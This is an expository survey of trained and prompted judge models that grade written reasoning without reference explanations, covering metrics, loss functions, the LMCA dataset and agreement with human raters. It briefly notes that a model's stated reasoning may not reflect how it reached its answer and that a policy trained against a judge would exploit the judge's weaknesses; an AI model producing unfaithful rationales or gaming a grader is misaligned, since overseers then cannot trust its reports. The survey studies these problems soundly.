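# Trained judge models that grade reasoning without a reference explanation: reliability, calibration and agreement with human raters

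## What it means to grade reasoning without a reference

A judge model is a language model that grades text written by another model or a person. Developers use judges to compare systems, mark students' work and supply the reward when they train other models. Much of what judges now grade is rationales, which are written reasoning in support of an answer, a claim or a decision. Ideally, the judge could compare a rationale with a reference explanation, a trusted rationale for the same question, but usually nobody has written one. Grading is then reference-free, meaning that the judge works from the question, the rationale, a rubric (written criteria) and what it has learned about good reasoning. A prompted judge is a general model given only instructions. A trained judge is a model that developers have fine-tuned for grading, mostly on examples that people have rated.

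A simple example is the question: "A cyclist has ridden 16 kilometres of a 64-kilometre route. What fraction of the route is that, in lowest terms?" Here are two rationales.

Two solutions simplify 16/64, the fraction of a route that a cyclist has ridden. The first divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. The second cancels the digit 6, because it appears both above and below the line, and also gets 1/4.

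One rationale simplifies 16/64 by dividing the numerator and denominator by a common factor, and another strikes out the 6s. Both reach the correct answer, 1/4, but striking out matching digits is not a valid method, because the same step turns 12/24 into 1/4 when the true value is 1/2. The invalid rationale reads as smoothly as the valid one, and a program that checks only final answers passes both.

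### What the judge receives and returns

A reference-free judge receives the question, the rationale and a rubric, which can be very short. *SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) asked GPT-4 whether a response answered its question "in a well-justified manner" and requested a score from 1 ("incomprehensible and wrong") to 5 ("clear and correct"), with one worked example to set the format. The judge returns a number, preceded by a written critique if the prompt asks for one. On that scale the division rationale should get a 5. The cancelling rationale is harder to score because it is clear and its answer is correct, but it contains a bad step, and the rubric has no rule for how much to deduct for one.

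Pointwise grading gives one rationale a score or a pass/fail verdict on its own, while pairwise grading picks the better of two rationales for the same question. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes the pairwise task as a function, f: (i, r_m, r_n) ↦ s with s ∈ {m, n}, where i is the instruction and r_m and r_n are the two responses. The function has no value for "neither", so a pairwise judge has to pick a winner even when both rationales are invalid, such as when both cancel digits. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting the preferences that developers train models on, while pointwise scores matter where a grade has to stand alone, as in rubric marking and feedback to students. Two pointwise scores can also be turned into a pairwise choice by picking the rationale with the higher score, but a single pairwise choice can't be turned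 into scores.

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a suite of automatic metrics from Meta AI, includes some metrics that need a reference rationale and some that don't. Comparing a rationale with the source text (the question and its context), or comparing parts of the rationale with each other, is enough to catch one that contradicts the question or repeats itself. The metrics for missing steps and for redundant steps need the reference. A missing step leaves nothing in the rationale to examine, so a reference-free judge has to supply that step from its own knowledge.

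Automatic metrics can agree much less with human raters when they have no reference. On grade-school arithmetic, He and colleagues report that the best ROSCOE metric had a correlation with human ratings of 0.81 with references and 0.32 without them. The drop seems smaller for judge models. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models scored responses from 1 to 5, and their average accuracy at identifying the response that people preferred was 73.6% with a reference and 67.8% without one. Those were general responses to instructions, so the size of the difference may not carry over to rationales.

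References are expensive to write, and each usually gives only one rationale when a question often has several good ones. Someone can correctly reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by halving the numerator and denominator four times, but a grader that checks for resemblance to a reference that divides both by 16 could mark this down.

A judge without a reference explanation may still have the right answer. If a textbook prints 1/4 at the back with no working, the judge can check the result but can't use the key to tell whether it came from division or cancelling. In other settings, there is no answer key either. When an online shop uses a model to decide whether a product breaks a safety rule, nobody knows the right verdict at the time, and the rationale may be the only thing to inspect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the judge a "reference answer" for factual tasks on which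 its own knowledge may be unreliable. In this literature, that phrase can mean a bare result or a complete model response.

### Four ways a step can fail

Researchers have used dozens of overlapping words for what makes a reasoning step good. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, sort them into four criteria. The cyclist's question can supply a failing step for each:

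- **Groundedness**: the step is true to the question and to any documents that come with it. "The route is 46 kilometres long" fails.
- **Validity**: the step contains no error and follows from what came before. "The two sixes cancel" fails.
- **Coherence**: earlier steps have supplied what this step needs. "Dividing the 4 and the 16 by 4 gives 1/4" fails if it comes straight after "The fraction is 16/64", because nothing has yet turned 16/64 into 4/16.
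- **Utility**: the step helps to reach the right answer. "64 is also the square of 8" fails.

The incoherent step in that list is true, and a patient reader can fill the gap before it, so a step can be valid without being coherent. Whether a gap is too big is partly subjective. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a step from a science dataset, "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators marked as necessary and another as unnecessary.

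Validity and utility can also differ, and this difference matters more for judges. One common measure of a step's utility is the chance of reaching the correct answer from that point on, which is popular because it needs only an answer key and no human labels. The cancelling step scores very well on that measure. Such cases are not rare. The survey cites ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-checked solutions, where up to 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer on olympiad-level problems contained invalid reasoning.

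An evaluator that is good at judging one criterion is not always good at judging another. In the results that Lee and Hockenmaier collected, evaluators' scores on validity correlated with their scores on coherence, but only weakly with their scores on groundedness. Evaluators trained on utility labels were much worse at spotting invalid steps than evaluators trained from the same base model on validity labels. A judge that returns one number for "overall quality" therefore mixes several abilities in proportions that nobody has set.

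The four criteria fit a finished argument better than a long exploratory one. Recent models often write a wrong step, then go back and correct it. The wrong step scores low on validity and utility, even though the correction is desirable.

### Sound, persuasive, faithful

A grade for "good reasoning" can answer three different questions. Is the reasoning sound? Does it persuade? Did it actually produce the answer?

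Soundness is mostly a matter of groundedness, meaning the facts are right, and validity, meaning the steps follow. The technical literature usually calls persuasiveness "plausibility". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and contrast it with faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a court that sees a model's prediction of reoffending along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on the model being right. Readers compare the steps with what they believe the correct steps are, so someone who half remembers that things "cancel"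 in fractions may find the cancelling rationale convincing.

A judge that has learned from human ratings could pick up the same weakness. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests for a similar one. The benchmark starts from reasoning chains of at least five steps, all labelled correct, and has a language model rewrite one middle step so that it still sounds mathematical but no longer follows. All three judge models tested caught the same 79.8% of these planted errors, and at least one judge missed each of the rest.

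The title of that benchmark can mislead readers because it uses "faithfulness" to mean logical fit between steps. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word in a different sense, and only theirs bears on whether the rationale produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier found both senses in wide use.

Reading a rationale cannot settle whether it is faithful, meaning whether it describes how the model reached its answer. A model that justifies 16/64 = 1/4 by division may have divided, or it may have seen the equation many times in training and composed a derivation to fit the result. The text is the same in either case. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the general point that the text may be a valid path to the solution without being the computation that the model performed. A rationale can also be faithful but unsound, as when a model cancels digits and writes that it did.

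Testing faithfulness requires interfering with the reasoning process. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) shows why. Let m be the intermediate steps a model wrote, y its answer, and C a fixed procedure that works out which answer a set of steps implies. Checking how often C(m) = y measures consistency, and a model can pass by reaching y through a shortcut that happens to agree with its steps. So the experimenter replaces the steps with altered ones, m\*, and checks whether the model's new answer is C(m\*). In a fact-checking task, for example, the steps are yes-or-no answers to sub-questions about a claim, and the experimenter flips them. If the verdict doesn't change, the model was not relying on the steps.

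People who only read a model's reasoning are bad at guessing which earlier sentences a later one depends on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took reasoning that two open models had written for easy maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded whether a later sentence changed its meaning when the model regenerated it. Eighty university graduates then tried to pick which of four earlier sentences had caused the change when deleted. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one item the target was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence it depended on was the model's "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the earlier sentence that gave the length of the sprint. The test is harsh, because the problem also gives the length, so the model loses little when the restatement is deleted.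 The result still shows that following the logic of a text is a poor guide to what the model used, and a judge model has only the same text those readers had.

Even with interventions, it remains unsettled whether stated reasoning is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, notes that the decision process is not directly observable, and that the proxy tests for faithfulness make different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) treat imperfect faithfulness as something to measure and improve, and validity as a separate property to check mechanically wherever possible, by recomputing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying the tool calls. They regard judging by rubric as a fallback that gives weaker evidence. A judge's grade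 is therefore at best evidence that the reasoning is sound, and provides very little information about whether it is faithful.

### From automatic metrics to trained judges

ROSCOE was an early attempt to score rationales without references, and it did so without asking a language model for an opinion. It turns each sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and gives each step h_i the alignment score

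α_i = [1 + max_j cos(h_i, s_j)] / 2,

which approaches 1 when some sentence s_j of the source resembles the step. Other metrics in the suite use a small classifier's estimate that two sentences contradict each other, or a language model's estimate of how natural the text is.

Golovneva and colleagues tested the suite with Somers' D, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two orderings agree. When they planted errors in correct rationales, the best reference-free metric scored above 0.9 on four of six datasets. On real model output annotated by experts, the best values ranged from about 0.54 to 0.82, but these were selected after the fact as the highest across many metrics and error types. The metric scores also varied between datasets, so a cut-off that detected repetition in one would have flagged nearly every rationale in another, including the clean ones.

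Other researchers approached the problem through information. A rationale should tell the reader something that the question and answer do not. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, build for each question an empty rationale b that merely joins question and answer into a sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two models to predict the answer y, one (g′) from b alone and one (g) from b together with the real rationale r. The score is

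REV = −log g′\[b\](y) + log g\[r, b\](y).

A positive score means that r made the answer easier to predict than b did, zero means that it added nothing, and a negative score means that it made the answer harder to predict. The formula doesn't require y to be correct or r to be true. Chen and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, yet LaMDA's rationales had a slightly higher average score, 0.99 against 0.92. Each model's rationales added new support for the answers it had given, whether or not those answers were correct.

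A second problem is that a rationale can make the answer easy to predict just by stating it. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) added the words "The answer is True", or their opposite, to human-written lists of facts, and the average REV score rose from −0.038 to 0.145. Their own method uses a small model to find the words that give the answer away, rewrites those words to suggest other answers, and trains the evaluator on all the versions so that it learns to ignore such words. The same additions barely changed this method's average score, which went from 0.115 to 0.119. Its correlation with people's ratings of individual rationales was 0.36, against 0.05 for REV, which is a clear improvement but still weak agreement. Jiang and colleagues state that the method measures only informativeness, not factual accuracy or consistency.

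By 2023 it had become practical to ask a strong language model to grade reasoning. He et al. had GPT-4 grade 756 rationales from four of the ROSCOE datasets and compared its scores with experts' ratings of overall quality. Their improved prompt, SocREval, tells the model to answer the question itself, then write an analysis of the rationale, and then give a score that covers both the explanation and the answer.

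| Somers' D with human ratings | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Inference (e-SNLI) | Reading (DROP) | Commonsense (Cosmos QA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, best reference-free metric | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, SocREval prompt | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The ROSCOE figures are lower here than in the ROSCOE paper largely because each metric is compared with overall quality rather than with the type of error it detects best. On arithmetic, much of the gain comes from instructing the judge to answer the problem first, which alone raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.74. The judge in effect writes its own reference, which can help only to the extent that it can solve the problem. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 also tended to overrate rationales that led to wrong answers, and the longer prompt reduced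 this tendency. GPT-4 was grading reasoning from much weaker GPT-3 models, and He et al. left open how well it would grade its own.

A prompted grader relies on the model's own idea of good reasoning, but a grader can also be fitted to human ratings. *ReScorer* (Mohta, de Silva and colleagues, 2024) fits a very small grader for product classification at Amazon, where a classifier decides whether a product falls under a policy and gives a reason. The grader combines 14 ROSCOE metrics using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1, with the weights fitted to human labels. Annotators only had to rate reasons, which is cheaper than writing reference explanations. On the full test set, the grader reached a Somers' D of 0.62, against 0.55 for a prompted Claude model and 0.03 for the best single ROSCOE metric.

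Most of that success came from artificial examples. Annotators had rated 2,906 reasons as high quality, 4 as medium and 52 as low, so Mohta and colleagues made extra bad examples by attaching reasons to the wrong products. On the human-rated reasons alone, ReScorer scored −0.11 and the prompted model 0.23. Even these scores are weak evidence, because the test set was a fifth of the data and so held roughly ten reasons that people had rated low, and a scorer that assigned grades at random scored −0.31.

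A more important limit is that a weighted sum of surface measurements can't detect whether the reasoning is right. One of the hard cases at Amazon was a vegetable oil that might be for cooking or for the skin, and whose description would include "organic" and "cold-pressed" either way. Mohta and colleagues observe that grading the reason essentially requires solving the classification problem. Grading the cancelled sixes likewise requires some arithmetic. A language model has a chance of doing this, unlike a regression over 14 metrics, so it made sense to fine-tune the language model itself on graded examples. Other groups had already begun to do so. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) attributes the development of specialised judges such as Auto-J, JudgeLM and Prometheus to the limited correlation between prompted judges and human preference. Running cost was another reason to want a smaller judge.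 Mohta and colleagues estimated that their prompted judge, which they had to query several times per reason, cost about $2,000 per million reasons.

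## Training a judge to score one rationale

To train a pointwise judge, developers put each human-rated rationale into a prompt with its question and a rubric, then adjust the model's weights to bring its scores closer to the human ratings. Each training example is a pair (x, y\*), where x is the whole prompt and y\* is the human rating, usually without reasons for it. Developers must decide how to get a number from a model that produces text, and how heavily to penalise each wrong number.

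### Reading a score from the digit probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write. If the prompt asks for a single digit, the probabilities of "0" to "9" at that point form a distribution over scores. *JudgeMoE* (2026) defines two ways of turning the distribution into one number. The hard score is the most probable digit. The soft score is the expected value,

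ŷ = Σ_k k · p(k | x),

which adds up the digits, each weighted by its probability. A judge that gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 8 has a hard score of 7 and an expected score of 7.4. If the 40% went to 2 instead, the hard score would still be 7, but the expected score would drop to 5.

The most probable digit is the best guess when only exact matches count, but the expected value is better when the penalty for an error grows with its square. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) switched one judge from the most probable digit to the expected value without retraining it, and its average correlation with the target scores rose from 0.521 to 0.617. (The correlation is Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.) *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results with a smaller gain, from 0.591 to 0.607, for Prometheus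 2, an open judge model. Calculating the expected value requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

### Four training objectives

Suppose an expert has given a rationale a 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. Under cross-entropy, the usual training objective, the judge's loss is −log p(3). The loss falls as the judge puts more probability on 3, but it doesn't depend on how the rest is spread over the other scores. A judge split evenly between 3 and 4 has the same loss as one split evenly between 3 and 9, although mistaking a 3 for a 9 is far worse than mistaking it for a 4.

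A regression-aware loss uses the distance between scores. Its simplest form is (ŷ − 3)², the squared difference between the judge's expected score ŷ and the expert's rating of 3. This loss distinguishes the two judges above, but it constrains only the expected score. A judge that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 6 has an expected score of 3 and a loss of zero, even though it gives no probability to the rating the expert chose.

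A bell-shaped target specifies the whole distribution. It gives each digit k the weight

q_k ∝ exp(−(k − 3)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the bell, and the loss is −Σ_k q_k log p(k). With σ = 1, the target has about 40% on 3, 24% on each of 2 and 4, 5% on each of 1 and 5, and less than half a percent on each of 0 and 6. The judge that chose 0 and 6 has put its probability where the target has almost none, so its loss is very high.

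The table shows the three losses for four judges. The first three judges assign a probability of 0.1% to each remaining digit, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

| Judge's probabilities (expert rating: 3) | Expected score | Cross-entropy on "3" | Squared error | Loss with bell-shaped target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 0, half on 6 | 3.0 | 6.91 | 0.00 | 6.85 |
| Half on 3, half on 9 | 6.0 | 0.70 | 8.91 | 4.43 |
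| Half on 3, half on 4 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 2.93 |
| Same bell as the target | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.42 (the minimum) |

The bell-shaped label can also be centred between two digits, which avoids rounding. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025) reports that, for photographs, rounding average ratings to one of five levels produced errors 10 to 35 times larger than a bell-shaped label did. The width of the bell is an assumption about how much human ratings vary. Where several people have rated the same item, developers can use the actual spread instead. For example, *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains a judge to match the share of raters who chose each score.

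Many judges write a short assessment before they give a score, so their training data has to include assessments as well. TRACT's training set has about 100,000 examples, and GPT-4 wrote both the assessments and the scores. Chiang and colleagues combine squared error on the score with cross-entropy on the text:

L = λ(ŷ(x, s) − y\*)² − log p(s, y\* | x),

where s is the assessment and λ sets the balance. The last term covers the correct score as well as the text, so a judge can no longer reach a low loss by betting on 0 and 6.

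A judge trained this way came to depend on GPT-4's assessments. On the training examples, its typical error was 0.12 points when it worked from GPT-4's assessment and 0.63 when it wrote its own, as it must in use. TRACT therefore adds a second stage, in which the partly trained judge writes a new assessment for every example and a fresh copy of the starting model is trained on those assessments, paired with the original scores. The typical error was then 0.45 with either set of assessments. Average correlation over four test sets rose from 0.556 after one stage to 0.650 after two. A judge that Chiang and colleagues trained with squared error to give a score and no assessment reached 0.623, so the written assessment added fairly little. The training data all came from GPT-4 and concerned chatbot responses in general, so TRACT is better evidence about fitting scores than about agreeing with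 human raters.

Reinforcement learning lets the judge search for assessments that lead to better scores. For each example the judge writes several assessments, 16 in REAL's main experiments. Each one earns a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A common reward is 1 for the right score and 0 for any other, so when the right score is 5, a 4 earns no more than a 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead use

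r = −(ŷ − y\*)² + λ log p(y\* | x, s),

which falls with the squared error of the expected score. Because this reward depends on the judge's own digit probabilities, each update does two things: it makes useful assessments more likely, and it directly corrects the probabilities that follow them.

Applying squared error to the digit that the judge prints works much less well than applying it to the expected score. If most assessments already lead to the right digit, they all get the same reward, so the judge can't learn which are better. Their expected scores can still differ, for example 4.99 after one assessment and 4.70 after another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues started from a TRACT judge with an average correlation of 0.632. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised it to 0.641, squared error on the printed digit to 0.634, and squared error on the expected score to 0.679. The last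 improvement came from the three test sets that differ from the training data. On the fourth, which resembles the training data, the correlation fell from 0.939 to 0.932.

### LMCA: expert ratings of philosophical critiques

Few datasets contain careful human ratings of arguments on questions that nobody can settle. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents one, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which covers philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Its premise is that people who disagree about free will can still largely agree on whether a particular argument about it is good. Each item pairs a position text with a critique of it. The critique is a rationale for the claim that the position fails, and a judge has to grade it without a reference critique.

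One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs and that all of her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A plausible but mistaken critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what somebody believes, and three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique is that the second premise contains the hidden "ought", because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, as a prompted judge, gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

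The rubric has seven scores, each from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. The other scores cover clarity, irrelevant material ("dead weight"), whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and overall quality. Raters start the overall score from strength × centrality, then adjust it for insight, precision and errors. For example, a critique that half refutes a claim that supports half the position starts at 0.25. Raters often disagree about how to divide the credit between strength and centrality, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they compare a model's detailed ratings with human ones.

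LMCA depends heavily on one rater. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and the next most active rater scored 211. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Cooper had rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques the dataset then contained. Carefully rating even a short pair of texts takes about 5 to 15 minutes. The raters mostly agree on clear cases such as Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, but not on everything. Cooper gave an overall score of 0.35 to a critique of the claim that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, while three colleagues gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, so a judge trained on Cooper's ratings learns a much lower score than the colleagues gave. Judge models also had a small influence on the labels, because Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest judges.

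Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. The researchers selected some of these by generating many critiques, having their best judge models rate them all, and choosing by hand from those on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly. This procedure yields difficult examples, but it also makes quality correlate with authorship. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could do well by recognizing who wrote a critique.

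The main measure in the 2025 paper is the weighted pairwise ranking error. For two critiques i and j of the same position, with expert ratings r_i > r_j, the loss is 0 if the judge also scores i higher, r_i − r_j if it scores j higher, and half of that difference if it scores them equally. The error is the average loss over the pairs for each position, then averaged over positions. By Cooper's ratings, putting the two Aunt Dahlia critiques in the wrong order gives a loss of 1, while swapping critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.02. Random scoring had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 dataset, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, had 0.080.

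The ranking error depends only on the order of critiques within a position, so a judge can score every critique too high without increasing its error. Positions with a single critique, 163 of the 442 in 2025, do not count. The public LMCA score that the research group Epoch AI charts cannot be compared with ranking errors because it is a correlation. Its estimated ceiling is about 0.85.

### A judge fine-tuned on LMCA

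*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 experiment with these ratings. The researchers started from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, and asked it for one digit with no written assessment, so a single pass through the network gives an expected score. This suited LMCA, which has many ratings but few comments, because a judge that writes assessments would have needed good examples to imitate. They used the bell-shaped target, centred on the expert's rating, and trained a small set of added weights while leaving the original model unchanged. They split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and went through each training set three times (called "epochs").

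Training reduced the ranking error on unseen critiques in all five splits. The trained judge closed about half the gap between the base model and Claude Opus 4.8, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models had the advantage of reasoning at length and having their scores averaged over three attempts.

Three epochs of training were too few. On one split, the base model's error was 0.1106, and it fell to 0.0758 with three epochs and 0.0532 with twelve. The longer run used fewer training critiques, 262 instead of 343, because the researchers set some aside for validation. Its error on unseen critiques was lower even though the judge ended up fitting its training ratings very closely, which is often a sign of memorising. This was a single run on one split, so the size of the extra gain is uncertain.

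Fine-tuning can raise agreement with human raters by teaching a model how they use the scale, without improving its judgement. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports that, in other rating tasks, some untrained judges used only a narrow band of scores, and one small model's toxicity ratings correlated negatively with people's, partly because it reversed the scale. Adding a few trained input vectors, with the model frozen, improved agreement. In the LMCA result, training must have changed how the judge ranked the critiques, because stretching or shifting the scores would leave their order, and therefore the ranking error, unchanged.

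Most of the improvement was in how the model scored bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The base model gave them an average of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or more. It gave 42 equally poor critiques written by people an average of 0.62 and scored 10% of them at 0.9 or more. After training, the model scored none in either group at 0.9 or more.

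The base model may have overrated critiques written in fluent, confident prose, in which case training could have helped simply by reducing that bias. Another possible explanation is that judge models helped choose the model-written critiques, so the bad ones in LMCA are partly those that judges tend to overrate. The researchers consider this a weak effect because nobody selected critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

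To test the first explanation, they had the judges score rewritten versions of the critiques. The trained judge kept its advantage over the base model, so that advantage did not come merely from memorising the wording of its training examples or recognising particular phrases. The base model's scores had also barely changed when the wording did, so exact wording was probably not the main reason it overrated bad critiques. The trained judge could still be relying on cues that survive paraphrasing. For example, it could mark down a critique that makes a generic complaint, or that lists several objections without developing any, even if it had not followed the argument.

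Translation into Mandarin changes the surface much more, and the results were less clear. In two of the five splits, the trained judge did worse than the base model on the translated critiques. The researchers suggest that they had stopped training too early. In the twelve-epoch run, on one split, the Mandarin error fell from 0.0980 for the base model to 0.0547. But three epochs had already reduced the error on that split to 0.0835, so the longer run does not show whether more training would fix the two splits where the judge got worse.

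All of these tests use critiques from the same pool as the training data, with the same main rater. A judge that had learned Cooper's personal standards, or the typical faults of critiques that get past other judges, would pass them all. Testing for this would require ratings from other experts and critiques that no judge had helped select. The researchers also expect that a policy trained to please this judge would find and exploit its weaknesses.

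### Whether reasoning before scoring helps

A judge that answers in a single pass cannot work through the argument in writing first. Before training, the researchers ran a small test of how this affects ranking error. Qwen's error was 0.1082 in a single pass and 0.0997 with written reasoning, a reduction of about 8%. Opus 4.8's error fell from 0.0651 to 0.0501, or about 23%. Part of the difference may come from averaging, because the scores with reasoning were means of three attempts. Opus's probabilities are not available, so the researchers approximated its single-pass score by turning off extended thinking, asking for a rating from 0 to 99 and averaging eight replies.

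Cooper and colleagues had found even less benefit in 2025, though they made a different comparison. Their prompted judges could all write an analysis before scoring, and they tested whether an additional "thinking" phase before the response improved the ranking. With thinking, the error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 but rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both differences were smaller than the margins of error, which were around 0.02. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on maths and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it does not carry over to philosophy.

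Longer reasoning does not guarantee a correct grade. Opus 4 analyzed the Aunt Dahlia critique against each score in the rubric and noted that the first premise only describes a belief, but it still accepted the objection. Worked examples in the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly and prevented some failures like this. The Opus 4.8 result suggests that newer models may gain more from reasoning, but it rests on one small test.

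### Reconstructing the raters' reasons

If reasoning does help, a judge needs examples of it to learn from, but raters seldom record why they chose a score. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct the missing reasons. They give a reasoning model the item and the raters' guidelines, and have it generate 16 chains of reasoning that each end in a rating. They keep only the first chain whose rating matches the human one. Then they fine-tune a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model to write both the reasoning and the rating.

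Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested this on eight rating tasks covering stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot responses. Average agreement with human ratings rose from 0.197 to 0.281 on Kendall's τ, a rank statistic similar to Somers' D. On student essays, the task closest to grading arguments, agreement rose from 0.202 to 0.322. Agreement on how complex a story was rose from 0.177 to 0.463, but agreement on how engaging it was fell from 0.275 to 0.048. They suspect that they had too little good data for that task.

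A reasoning chain that ends in the human rating may not resemble the rater's own reasoning. On a five-point scale, a generator that chose ratings at random would have a 97% chance of matching the human rating at least once in 16 attempts. The claim for the method is only that such reasoning is useful for training.

Fine-tuning on the ratings alone gave an average of 0.191, slightly worse than no training. This seems to conflict with the LMCA judge, which learned well from ratings alone, but the two experiments differ. Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained their ratings-only model on all the tasks together, whereas each model trained with reasoning specialised in one task. Their model was also much smaller than Qwen 3.6-27B, and their loss did not account for the distance between scores. In TRACT, replacing cross-entropy and the hard score with squared error and the expected score improved a judge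 that wrote no assessment from 0.488 to 0.623, so the choice of objective could explain part of the conflict.

The reconstructed reasoning can also help when developers cannot fine-tune a model. Zhang, Gao and colleagues had a language model condense it into more detailed rating guidelines and used these to prompt four large models, including GPT-5. Average agreement rose from 0.316 to 0.361, which was higher than the fine-tuned small model's agreement.

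### Learning a score for each quality

*Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) describes a judge at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that learned to score several qualities separately, whereas the LMCA judge learned one number per critique. Viewers of live streams write why they like or dislike what they are watching, and the judge selects which of these rationales are good enough to help train a recommendation system. It scores six qualities from 1 to 4: coherence, relevance, specificity, safety, grounding in the stream, and whether the text gives praise or complaint as requested. It also gives a seventh score for how usable the rationale is overall.

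Domain experts supplied the training labels by scoring real responses, rationales written by models, and rationales with planted defects. A planted defect might be praise where the question asked for a complaint, or a detail that never appeared in the stream. These defects provide examples of errors that are rare in ordinary data. The experts checked and scored each altered rationale themselves, since an edit can affect more qualities than the one it targets. They did not know where any rationale came from.

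The company trained two versions. A very small model gives all seven scores in one pass, quickly enough to decide whether a viewer earns a reward. The slower version has six specialist models, each trained on one quality and the evidence for it, and a reviewer model that turns their reports into an overall score without averaging. If relevance, safety, grounding or the direction of the opinion scores 2 or less, the overall score cannot exceed 2, so good writing cannot make up for an invented detail.

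On unseen streamers, the small model's overall score was off by 0.58 points on average before training and 0.35 after it. The specialists reduced this error to 0.29 without the reviewer and 0.20 with it, while experts differed from each other by 0.12. The reviewer used the same specialist scores, so its improvement came entirely from combining them more like the experts did. However, the untrained model was a weak baseline because it had only half a billion parameters. The rationales are also very short. In a sample of about 6,000, 82% had no more than ten Chinese characters. Texts that short contain hardly any steps to check, so the low error gives little reason to expect similar accuracy on a long argument.

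## Training a judge to choose between two rationales

People often find it easier to pick the better of two rationales than to score either one. A score depends on how the rater uses the scale. If a strict rater gives two rationales 3 and 5 and a lenient rater gives them 6 and 8, they still prefer the same rationale. A pairwise label records only that preference. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) both assume that rankings are much easier to collect than scores.

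Developers can also make pairs without human raters. For a maths question with a known answer, they sample many solutions from a model and pair one that reaches the answer with one that doesn't.

### From score differences to preferences

The older way to learn from pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each rationale a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If rationale a has score s_a and rationale b has score s_b, the probability that a rater prefers a is

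P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_a − s_b))).

Suppose a judge gives the division rationale for the cyclist's question a score of 2.0 and the cancelling rationale 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers division is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice. It is 0.20 if the rater chose division and 1.70 if the rater chose cancelling.

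Scores of 102 and 100.5 would also give 82%. Training therefore determines the differences between scores but not their absolute values. A high Bradley–Terry score means only that a rationale is probably better than one with a lower score, not that it is good.

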